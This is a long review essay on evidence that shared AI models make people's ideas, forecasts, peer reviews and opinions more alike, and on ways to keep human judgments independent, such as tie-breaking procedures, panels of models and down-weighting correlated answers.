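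Deciding how to divide $3 is very different from reaching a philosophical conclusion. Someone can give a stranger half the money without having a view on whether a promise still binds after the person who received it dies. Some of the policy proposals, such as a monthly cash grant for every adult, are closer to philosophical questions, but people's opinions on them depend on what they expect the policy to do as well as on what they value. Neither experiment's reported results show how AI changed the spread of people's answers to a philosophical question.

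A future experiment could put the question about the promise to users of one model, users of several models and unaided people, and ask everyone for an answer and a list of the considerations that mattered. The lists could reveal a difference between users of the one model and unaided people even if both groups were equally divided on the answer. For example, nearly all the users of that model might leave out the reason people extract such promises, while a fair number of the unaided people mention it.

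### Stories, essays and ideas

Experiments on creative work began earlier, and most found that AI makes people's work more alike. In the best-known early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), judges found the individual stories more creative, but different writers' stories resembled each other more.

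Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) attributes this similarity to the model proposing similar ideas to different users. Meincke and colleagues (2025) also found that brainstorming with ChatGPT made a group's ideas less diverse.

Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Their participants saw example ideas, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT, before offering their own. As a group, those who saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, but their individual ideas were no more creative. One possible reason is that people treated the AI's ideas as examples to depart from, whereas someone who brainstorms with a chatbot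 can use its ideas as they are. If so, the variety of a group's ideas may depend as much on how people receive an AI's ideas as on how varied the AI's ideas are.

More recent work mostly supports the earlier findings. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines what happens as a growing share of a population works with the same AI agent. The variety of the work as a whole declines, but individual work improves and takes less effort, so each person has a good reason to adopt the agent.

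Much of this research reveals little about people's conclusions. Short stories, for example, don't have any. Padmakumar and He (2023) studied argumentative essays, which do, and compared those that people wrote alone or with one of two models. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* counts this study among the first to show that writing with a model makes content more alike. To find out whether the writers' conclusions also converged, a researcher would have to record which side each writer took, preferably by asking them afterwards, because the model wrote some of the sentences.

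The measurements are also uncertain. Many of these studies use embeddings, which can exaggerate the similarity of texts on the same subject but may also miss kinds of variety that a human reader would notice, as *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) acknowledges.

Two findings suggest that using the same AI can make people's thinking more alike, as well as their writing. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites earlier work in which people's output stayed more alike after they had lost access to the AI. The model was no longer supplying any text, so their own habits or ideas must have changed. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* also cites evidence that writing with an AI can steer people towards viewpoints the model favours, which is much closer to a change in conclusions than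 similar wording is.

Sourati and colleagues describe how people who use the same model might think along similar lines even after rejecting all its suggestions, because the suggestions would still have determined what they thought about. According to long-standing theories of how people generate ideas, cues in the surroundings affect which memories become active and therefore which ideas come to mind. People in different places normally encounter different cues, but a model can give the same ones to millions of people.

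The variety of ideas matters most when a group needs only one good one. Suppose the town gives up on the bypass and asks 100 residents for other ways to reduce traffic. Without AI, they make 100 different proposals, whose quality averages 50 points with an SD of 10. The best of them will typically score about 75. With the same model, the average rises to 55, but the residents make only ten different proposals between them. The best of those will typically score about 70. Nearly every resident has a better idea than before, and the town has a worse one to build. (These figures are invented, and with 25 different proposals the two towns would come out about even.)

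The unaided town benefits only if the council can recognise the best of 100 proposals. If the council picks one at random, it does 5 points better on average with the AI. A council that can pick out good proposals but has time to read only ten would also do better with the AI, since the best of ten unaided proposals typically scores about 65.

Groups that develop ideas over time can settle on one solution too early. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* draws on research into collective problem solving in which partial contact between subgroups helped groups avoid this and do better. People who rely on the same family of models lack that separation, since in effect they are all in contact with the same persuasive source. The writers in the paper's study worked separately and did not discuss their ideas, so it does not show whether conversation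 among people would restore some of the lost variety.

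## Evidence from real use outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, people decide when to consult a model, what to ask it and whether to discuss the answer with anyone. Studies of such use are more realistic than experiments but harder to interpret, because researchers can rarely control who uses AI. Instead, they compare people before and after a model appeared, or users with non-users, and AI use is seldom the only difference.

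### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

Spiro used the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a dividing line, because few forecasters could have consulted such a model before then. On Metaculus, 179 yes-or-no questions were open both before and after the launch. For each one, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onwards, and checked whether the community had moved towards the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

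It had, with a correlation of 0.20, which is more than chance would easily produce. But forecasts also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models answered years later, when some of the outcomes may have been in their training data. The community could therefore have approached the models' answers without anyone consulting a model. To separate the two influences, Spiro fitted the equation

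movement = constant + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast).

The estimate of b₁ was 0.061, so the community moved about 6 per cent of the way to the outcome. The estimate of b₂ was 0.023, so it moved about 2 per cent of the way to the models' forecast, with a margin of error from −3 to 7 per cent. Movement towards the truth can therefore explain the pattern without any influence from AI. The variance of the forecasts did not fall either, though a test on crowd medians would miss convergence within each crowd.

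The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence, though it is better at ruling out a large one. If forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's forecast is 20 points above the median, the median rises by about 1.3 points when one forecaster in twenty copies the model. That is 7 per cent of the way to the model's forecast, the largest shift within the margin of error. The study would probably have detected much more copying than that.

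Even so, the study provides little evidence about today's users. It ended about two months after the launch, when the available ChatGPT was weaker than the models Spiro tested and may have given different forecasts. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, because they are experienced and were far more accurate.

### Errors that people already shared

In a third study, Spiro measured how far the models and the community overestimated the chance of events in five categories: economics, geopolitics, health, society and technology. Across these categories, the models' biases and the community's had a correlation of 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later ones. For technology, the models and the earlier community both overestimated by 25 percentage points, while the later community underestimated by 8.

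If people had absorbed the models' biases, the resemblance should have grown. Spiro concludes that the models instead learned existing human biases from their training data, and suggests that forecasters may since have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence.

Both conclusions rest on only five categories, which is very few. Leaving out technology lowers the earlier correlation from 0.87 to about 0.55. The later figure for technology comes from eight questions, so one different outcome would change it by 12.5 points. The change between the periods was not statistically significant. The events could also explain much of the pattern. If several technologies arrived later than anyone expected, people and models would both appear overoptimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other. Spiro lists only one figure per category for the models, and about three-quarters of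 the questions were from the earlier period. The models' pattern therefore probably reflects mostly the same events as the earlier community's, which would make those two patterns more alike.

Still, models plausibly repeat mistakes they learned from people, which would make homogenization harder to detect. Suppose that 80 per cent of the residents would have overlooked the new journeys without AI, and that 95 per cent overlook them after consulting a model. The average opinion hardly moves, because most people already held it, but the share who could have corrected the others falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A study of new errors or shifts in the average could easily miss this. Spiro describes the danger as AI confirming a bias that a disagreeing colleague might have challenged.

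### Variety in chat logs

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for shrinking variety in what users wrote in real conversations with ChatGPT's models. They were concerned about a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They treated shrinking variety as an early sign that a whole population might eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

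The data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year through a site that relayed their messages to OpenAI's models. The researchers used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

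To see how closely two concepts are related, they found the smallest branch containing both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that branch has B, the diversity of a set of concepts is

1 − log(average of T/B) / log T,

where the average is over random pairs. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if no two concepts have any branch in common short of the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. If every pair belongs to a branch of a thousand concepts, it is 0.5.

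Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. More strikingly, in all three cases with enough data, the trend in diversity turned downwards after the site switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues also compared the most active 1 per cent of users with themselves over time. All six of their measures indicated a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

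The feedback loop explains the drops only if new versions narrowed people's ideas because they had learned from earlier users. But a new version may also be better at certain tasks, refuse certain requests or attract different people, and any of these could change what users write about. Three dates are also a small sample, and usage trends change for many other reasons. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

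The diversity score is also very sensitive to repetition. If 999 of every 1,000 pairs of concepts are completely unrelated and the other pair is identical, the average of T/B is about 1,000, and the score is 0.5 again. A few users who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower the score as much as a general narrowing of ideas would. Topic entropy, which is less affected by this problem, fell after two of the switches but seemed to rise after the third.

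The study's most important limitation is that it measures what people wrote about, not what they concluded. Someone who defends the death penalty and someone who opposes it would mention many of the same concepts, so the score might not change if both came to the same conclusion.

### A model that learns from its users

Qiu and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show how the loop could produce a confident false belief. Each of n users gathers evidence about some quantity and reports a belief to an AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. The users treat the result as new evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports. This double counting makes them too confident, and they report that greater confidence to the AI, which repeats the mistake.

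Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The loop amplifies itself if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Early errors then grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group never reaches the truth. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

With millions of users, the condition seems easy to meet only if the AI gives each user a fixed weight. If it instead divides a total weight of 1 among its users, n × λ₁ is always 1, and the loop amplifies itself only if users trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may, but that is a much stronger assumption. The model also leaves out any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere and assumes that users don't realise the AI has been influenced by them.

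The researchers then ran the loop in words, using the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate a hundred people discussing four topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also served as the authority they consulted, which based its advice on what they had said. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale rather than in the middle. In one example, they began in two opposing clusters and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

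This shows that the loop can work in a group of language models, but the result may depend heavily on how the people were simulated. They were all copies of one model, so they started with the same tendencies. They also saw no new evidence, were told how much to trust the authority, and consulted it in every round. Real people talk to others and discover some of their mistakes.

### Peer review as a natural test

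Scientific peer review is a better place to look for lost independence. Editors ask several people to assess the same paper because each should notice different problems. Some conferences and journals publish the reviews, including thousands from before ChatGPT that can serve as a baseline without AI.

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raised the same problems. A language model listed the problems in each review and matched problems across reviews when the paper's authors could answer them with a single fix. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review with fewer. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the overlap averaged between 9 and 11 per cent from 2020 to 2023. It was 12.0 per cent in the reviews for the 2026 conference and 21.3 per cent in those for 2027, which reviewers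 wrote in autumn 2026.

Gusev also ran a program that flags text a model probably wrote or edited:

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged as AI text | 44.6% | 62.7% |
| Overlap, all pairs | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap, neither review flagged | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Overlap, both reviews flagged | 14.1% | 27.5% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Distinct problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
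| New problems in the third review | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Overlap nearly doubled, but the practical loss was smaller than that suggests. Three reviews of a 2027 paper raised 19 distinct problems, about one fewer than in 2026. They covered the same ground as 2.6 reviews with no overlap would have, compared with 2.8 the year before.

Flagged reviews might overlap more because some papers have obvious faults and also attract reviewers who use AI. Gusev therefore compared pairs of reviews of the same paper. Two flagged reviews still overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 4.5 percentage points in 2026 and 2027. Similar wording explains little of this gap, because measured overlap rose by less than one percentage point when a model rewrote older human reviews without changing what they said. The program also doesn't simply flag conventional reviewers, since pairs of reviews from before ChatGPT that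 scored high on it overlapped little or no more than other pairs.

This is probably the best evidence from real use that AI makes people's judgments, and not only their prose, more alike. A measure based on prose would have missed it, because the similarity of whole reviews, which Gusev computed with embeddings, hardly changed between 2026 and 2027. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated ICLR reviews of different papers resembled each other slightly more than other reviews did (0.486 compared with 0.467), but that could come from stock phrases.

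AI still may not explain the whole increase. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and that rise accounts for 3.7 of the 9.3 points. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and put them in their own words, which no program can detect from the text. But the 2027 review form also asked for "critical weaknesses" instead of just weaknesses, which may have led reviewers to concentrate on the same major faults. The number of papers doubled, and the additional ones may have had more obvious problems. Reviewers who choose to use AI may also differ from those who don't, even when they review the same paper.

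Greater overlap among reviewers isn't always bad, because an editor would want all of them to find a fatal flaw. Nobody knows which of the listed problems were real, so Gusev's results show that the reviewers converged, but not whether the panels became less accurate.

### Scores and a randomized trial

Reviewers' scores came to agree less, even as their criticisms became more similar. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimated that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying first-round judgments of a paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. On its own, the fall might suggest that reviewers had become more independent.

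Between 2023 and 2025, the papers became harder to tell apart by their ratings. The rating scale stayed the same, and the variance among ratings of a single paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third. The correlation between reviewers' ratings depends on the size of the second variance relative to the first, so it dropped even though reviewers disagreed no more than before. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether more of the papers were mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings.

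Models could in principle make reviewers' ratings more similar. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that models writing reviews without a human rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7. At ICLR, however, ratings of 5 became more common between 2023 and 2025, so reviewers copying a model's score are unlikely to be the main cause of that increase.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at ICML, another machine-learning conference. One policy barred reviewers from using AI, and the other let them use it to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who had to work without AI. For the other 15,191, some or all reviewers could use it. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions.

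That result is compatible with Gusev's, because average scores can stay the same while reviewers' criticisms become more alike. The contrast between the policies was also weak. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers barred from using AI admitted using it, and 36.5 per cent of the others admitted using it in ways the rules forbade. Only the conference's organisers could apply Gusev's measure to the two groups of papers to see whether the permissive policy increased overlap, because the public records do not show which policy applied to each review.

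Adding one AI reviewer to a panel is different from having all the reviewers consult AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that about a quarter of the points AI reviewers raised had no close counterpart in the human reviews, so one AI reviewer can add something new. A second would probably add less, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of people.

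### Topics in science and opinions in surveys

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study collectively by 4.63 per cent and reduces their engagement with one another by 22 per cent. It also reports that scientists who use AI nevertheless publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations.

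The narrower range of topics may have causes other than a shared adviser. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it have reason to move to those areas even if each uses a different system. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) suggests that researchers may also choose topics because work with AI attracts attention. That study counts any research since 1960 that used AI to collect or analyse data, most of which didn't involve asking a chatbot for advice. Scientists who adopt AI may also have been more productive before they adopted it. And a narrower range of topics doesn't imply more similar conclusions, since two teams can study the same protein and disagree about what it does.

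A survey that has asked the same questions for decades could show whether public opinion has become less varied since 2022, and whether the change is greater among people who often consult AI. No such study seems to exist yet. It would need to follow the same people over time, because elections, news and social media also change opinions, and people who use AI a lot are probably younger and better educated than average.

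The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) had language models play people in 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with or without an AI to consult. An AI instructed to stay neutral influenced opinions more in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views. If real groups behave the same way, a shared model might influence opinions most where people already agree. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test, not as findings about the public.

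### Models of long-run knowledge collapse

Some researchers worry that small losses of variety could accumulate over many years. Their mathematical models often include model collapse, in which AI systems trained on the output of earlier systems gradually lose variety and accuracy.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the result depends on whether people keep mentioning what a model tends to omit. Suppose 1 per cent of people would mention some rare consideration, and each model mentions it half as often as the text it learned from. The first model, which learned only from people, mentions it 0.5 per cent of the time. If later models learn half from people and half from the previous model, and people keep mentioning it at the original rate, the figure settles at about 0.33 per cent. But if people come to mention it only as often as the latest model does, the figure halves with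 each generation, falling towards zero.

The published models differ mainly in what they assume about people's incentives. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, assume that using AI benefits each person but degrades the material that future systems learn from. Everyone can then end up worse off, even though each person made a sensible choice. The size of the harm depends on how much AI output returns to the training data and how strong people's incentive is to do the task without AI.

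Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to public knowledge, but AI advice reduces the effort they make. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that its result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. It also cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The decline is consistent with the theory, but programmers may just be getting routine questions answered elsewhere.

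*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) focuses on variety among people. It assumes that culture advances when a few people in each generation do better than the best example they learned from. If AI makes people more alike, fewer will be exceptional and progress will slow, even if the average person improves.

The model in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) tracks human skill, AI skill, the size and quality of a shared archive, and demand for AI's answers. It can produce growth, stagnation or recovery as well as collapse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model in which people avoid the loss by learning something afresh when the AI's answer fails. They have to notice the failure first, which is easier when a program breaks than when an answer leaves out a consideration.

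Real data do not yet show such a collapse in the models themselves. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims rose over three years in most model families, although web search results were still more varied. Developers may have offset any loss by choosing better training data. Nobody has made a comparable count of the claims people believe.

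## Tests of ways to keep judgments independent

One way to keep a model's mistakes from influencing a person is to have the two judge the same case separately and compare their answers only afterwards. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simple version in which the answer stands if the person and the AI agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't.

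### A second person to break ties

If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the procedure is right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for a majority vote of three such people. In six sets of real decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments.

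The more common practice is to show people the AI's advice and let them decide. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two methods on ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments about medical images, online reviews, news headlines, deepfakes and the risk of reoffending. They simulated the procedure using answers that people had given without AI, working out what it would have decided for every pairing of a first and a second person. The procedure beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

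People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, advised people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person agreed with the first only 47 per cent of the time. Since the second person never saw the AI's answer, some cases must mislead people and AI alike. These differences made the procedure 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

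These figures also show that the procedure's final decisions depended more on the AI than advised people's decisions did. If a hundred clinics assessed the same scan with the same AI, those using a tie-breaker would share more of its errors than those whose doctors saw its advice. The procedure keeps people's judgments independent of the AI but gives the AI a vote in every final decision. When many people judge the same case, an organiser can avoid this by pooling their unaided answers and counting the AI's answer once.

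The main drawback is that the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and that person has to be good at the task. In 16 further comparisons by Berger and colleagues, AI advice with an explanation outperformed the procedure three times. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people did correctly only 51 per cent of the time, so the second person's deciding vote was little better than chance. A hospital could reserve its senior doctors for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases.

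### Recording a view before asking

People can also write down their own answer before they consult a model. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues analysed, the AI label had less influence relative to other people's judgments when participants saw it after forming a first impression, but it still had more influence than three of those judgments combined. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also stated their leaning first, and the gap between the two camps still narrowed by a fifth. Recording a view first may weaken a model's influence, but it doesn't reliably stop people from converging.

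The record itself may be more useful, because it lets people hand in two answers. In the earlier example, 100 people with independent errors each moved halfway towards a model's estimate, which made them more accurate individually but raised the error of their average from 1.0 to 2.5. If they had also handed in their first answers, each person could have acted on the improved estimate while the organiser averaged the first answers, keeping the crowd's error at 1.0. The other crowd in that example shared an error from the start. Its organiser could mix the model's estimate into the average and get an error of about 3.9, as low as if everyone had consulted the model.

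Collecting two answers takes extra time, and the first is useful only if people give it unaided. Many reviewers in the ICML trial used AI although the rules barred it. Even unaided, someone who has asked a model similar questions for years may already have absorbed some of its errors.

### Different advice for different people

Fügener and colleagues, whose photograph experiment showed the loss of human knowledge, suggest personalizing the AI's advice. They report that this works well for both individuals and crowds.

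Lu and colleagues simulated a more direct approach, in which each user gets a separate AI signal instead of the same one. Sixty simulated users judged a story in turn, and their own impressions were right 70 per cent of the time. In the most realistic version, 60 per cent of users gave the AI too little weight and 40 per cent gave it too much. When users shared a signal that was right 85 per cent of the time, the crowd was also right 85 per cent of the time. Separate signals of the same accuracy raised this to 99 per cent. When the signals were right only 60 per cent of the time, replacing the shared signal with separate ones raised the crowd's accuracy from 77 to 88 per cent.

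They also simulated calling in an expert whenever the crowd was slow to settle, since slowness can indicate that the AI is wrong. This worked less well in the mixed crowd, because users who trusted the AI too much often settled the matter at once. With the stronger AI, the expert was called in only 13 per cent of the time.

The simulations of separate signals assume that their errors are unrelated, which is far from true of real models. In the crowd of 100, replacing the one model with five whose errors are unrelated would reduce the error of the average from 2.5 to 1.2. If the five models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, about what Fortuna and Bertalanič found for different models on the Fermi problems, the error of the average would fall only to 2.1. With the same correlation, giving each of the 100 people a different model would reduce it only to 2.0.

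Personalization does not necessarily make users' errors different either. A model that slants its advice towards what each user already believes can keep their conclusions different while passing the same error to all of them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found a related problem with AI agents that made choices for people. Personalized agents picked less popular items than the participants themselves had, but people with unusual tastes mostly did not get more unusual selections than anyone else, so the variety did not reflect differences between the people. Some of it may also have come from the study's design, which prevented each agent from picking the items its participant had chosen.

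### Panels of AI advisers

A service could show everyone the answers of all five models instead of dividing users among them. If people move halfway towards the average of those answers, the crowd's average has the same error as before, because it contains the same mixture. But each person gets better advice, so the typical individual error falls from 5.6 to 5.1 with five unrelated models, and to 5.4 with models whose errors correlate at 0.6. For averages, showing everyone all five answers is therefore better than dividing users among the models.

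Votes work differently, because people who follow a panel's majority discard the minority's answer. Suppose that half of a large crowd copies AI advice, the rest are right 60 per cent of the time, and five unrelated models are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the copiers all follow the majority of the models, the crowd's vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If they divide evenly among the models, it is right about 97 per cent of the time. Both figures are well above the 80 per cent that results when all the copiers share one model, but correlated errors among the models would reduce both gains.

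Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on people. In the main study, 260 participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on 70 per cent of the cases, and could change their answer. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (74 compared with 71 per cent) and dating (68 compared with 64), but not clearly on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

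People followed a unanimous panel even when it was wrong. On the income task with three advisers, participants who were initially right kept their answer only 21 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, but 60 per cent of the time when one adviser dissented from the wrong majority. More disagreement did not always help, as consulting five advisers who split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

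The advisers were simple prediction programs, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so people might respond differently to several chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba reported each person's accuracy but not how closely people's errors matched. Since participants judged the same cases and the program drew a separate panel for each participant, researchers could use the existing answers to check whether their errors became more alike.

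A unanimous panel deserves less trust when its members share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 91 per cent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and the best single model scored 71.8. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

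Users may also draw the wrong conclusion from disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, there will be at least two on each side in 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost always right. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and split eight to six, the majority still has an 85 per cent chance of being right. Models that share errors would typically disagree less often, which could make them look more reliable than an independent panel.

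### Prompting for variety

Changing the prompt is cheaper than running several models, and a company can do it without effort from users. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. One was the poet instruction, which made the most common metaphor less dominant without clearly adding new ideas. Another, which told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else, had much the same result. All five made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that fitted no single idea also rose from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

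Telling a model to avoid the usual answer does little harm when someone wants a metaphor, but it would produce errors when someone asks what year a bridge opened, because the usual answer is probably the right one.

Prompting has had mixed results on estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team of five models a different method for breaking a Fermi problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts they had tested. Asking models to list the factors and having a program multiply them made the estimates much worse, because the factors were wrong.

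They also tried correcting the answers with a simple formula fitted to questions with known answers. Without the correction, a team of thirty copies was typically 1.5 per cent more accurate than a single copy, and with it, 4.3 per cent more accurate. The correction removed a model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, but not its particular error on each question. None of these tests covered asking the model what its answer had left out, which would have helped most with the bypass.

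### Worse answers for some users

Varying the advice could mean giving some people worse answers to keep the group's judgments independent. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together wants the best available answer and doesn't benefit when a stranger gets a different one. Deliberately giving that person a less reliable answer would be hard to defend, especially without telling them.

Adding random variation makes individual answers less accurate without improving the average. If a developer adds a random error with an SD of 5 to each answer in the crowd of 100, the typical individual error rises from 5.6 to 6.1, but the error of the average hardly changes because the answers still centre on the same wrong number. Variation improves the average only when the answers are wrong for different reasons.

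A better version of the remedy varies only what is uncertain. Every resident who asks about the bypass could get the same cost, route and traffic counts, but the forecast of how much traffic will fall could use different reasonable methods for different residents. If nobody knows which method is best, no resident can expect a worse answer than anyone else, and the methods' errors partly cancel in the town's average. Lu and colleagues' simulations do not test this idea because they varied the whole signal.

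The reply seems right in principle, but for a forecast it is usually better to show everyone the full range. That gives the crowd's average the same mixture of methods and gives each person more information. Varying what users see makes more sense when there is too much to show, such as forty considerations about the road. The model could then give everyone the important ones and vary the minor ones. This depends on knowing which are minor, and it cannot add a consideration that all the model's answers leave out, as they did the new journeys.

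Sasahara and colleagues warn that a system answering millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement if it treats a contested issue as settled. On a question of value, such as whether a promise still binds after one party dies, a model could give every user the strongest case for each side. No user would then get a worse answer for the sake of variety.

### Giving shared sources less weight

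When people have already consulted the same model, an organiser can still reduce the weight of their answers. Suppose a council collects estimates from 100 residents. Forty worked alone and have independent errors with an SD of 10. The other 60 moved halfway towards the same model's answer, so each has a typical error of 5.6, and their errors correlate at 0.2. Their effective number is

60 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) = 4.7.

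Advised residents are more accurate than unaided ones. Their errors have a variance of 31.25 instead of 100, so one independent judge of that accuracy is worth 3.2 unaided residents. The 60 advised residents are worth 4.7 such judges, or about 15 unaided residents, so each should get a quarter of an unaided resident's weight.

| How the council combines the answers | Error of the result |
|---|---|
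| More weight for advised residents, as individually more accurate | 2.2 |
| Equal weight for all 100 | 1.7 |
| Only the 40 unaided residents | 1.6 |
| A quarter of the weight for each advised resident | 1.3 |

Counting everyone equally gives a slightly worse result than discarding the 60 advised answers, but those answers improve the result when they are weighted correctly. Weighting people by their individual accuracy gives the worst result, although it looks the most reasonable to someone who tests residents one at a time. Advised residents are together never worth more than 16 unaided ones, however many take part.

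In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on AI judges. They measured how often models failed together on questions with known answers, focusing on easy questions because joint failures there are more surprising. They then gave less weight to judges whose errors resembled those of the other judges or of the model being assessed. This made the verdicts 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Some of the gain may have come from the method also giving more weight to more accurate judges.

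Kohli tested two established ways of weighting votes. They closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. On the set with the largest gap, 22 points, that would be at most 2.4 points. These results suggest that better weighting raises accuracy by a few points when all the judges make related errors. It can help the council more because 40 of the residents never asked the model.

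With people, it is hard to find out who consulted which AI model. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose when an AI label may have influenced the judgments they display. A council could ask residents which model they used, though some might not answer truthfully, and it would still need past questions with known answers to estimate how strongly residents' errors correlate. If it cannot get that information, it could ask a random subset of residents to work without AI and compare their answers with those of the rest.
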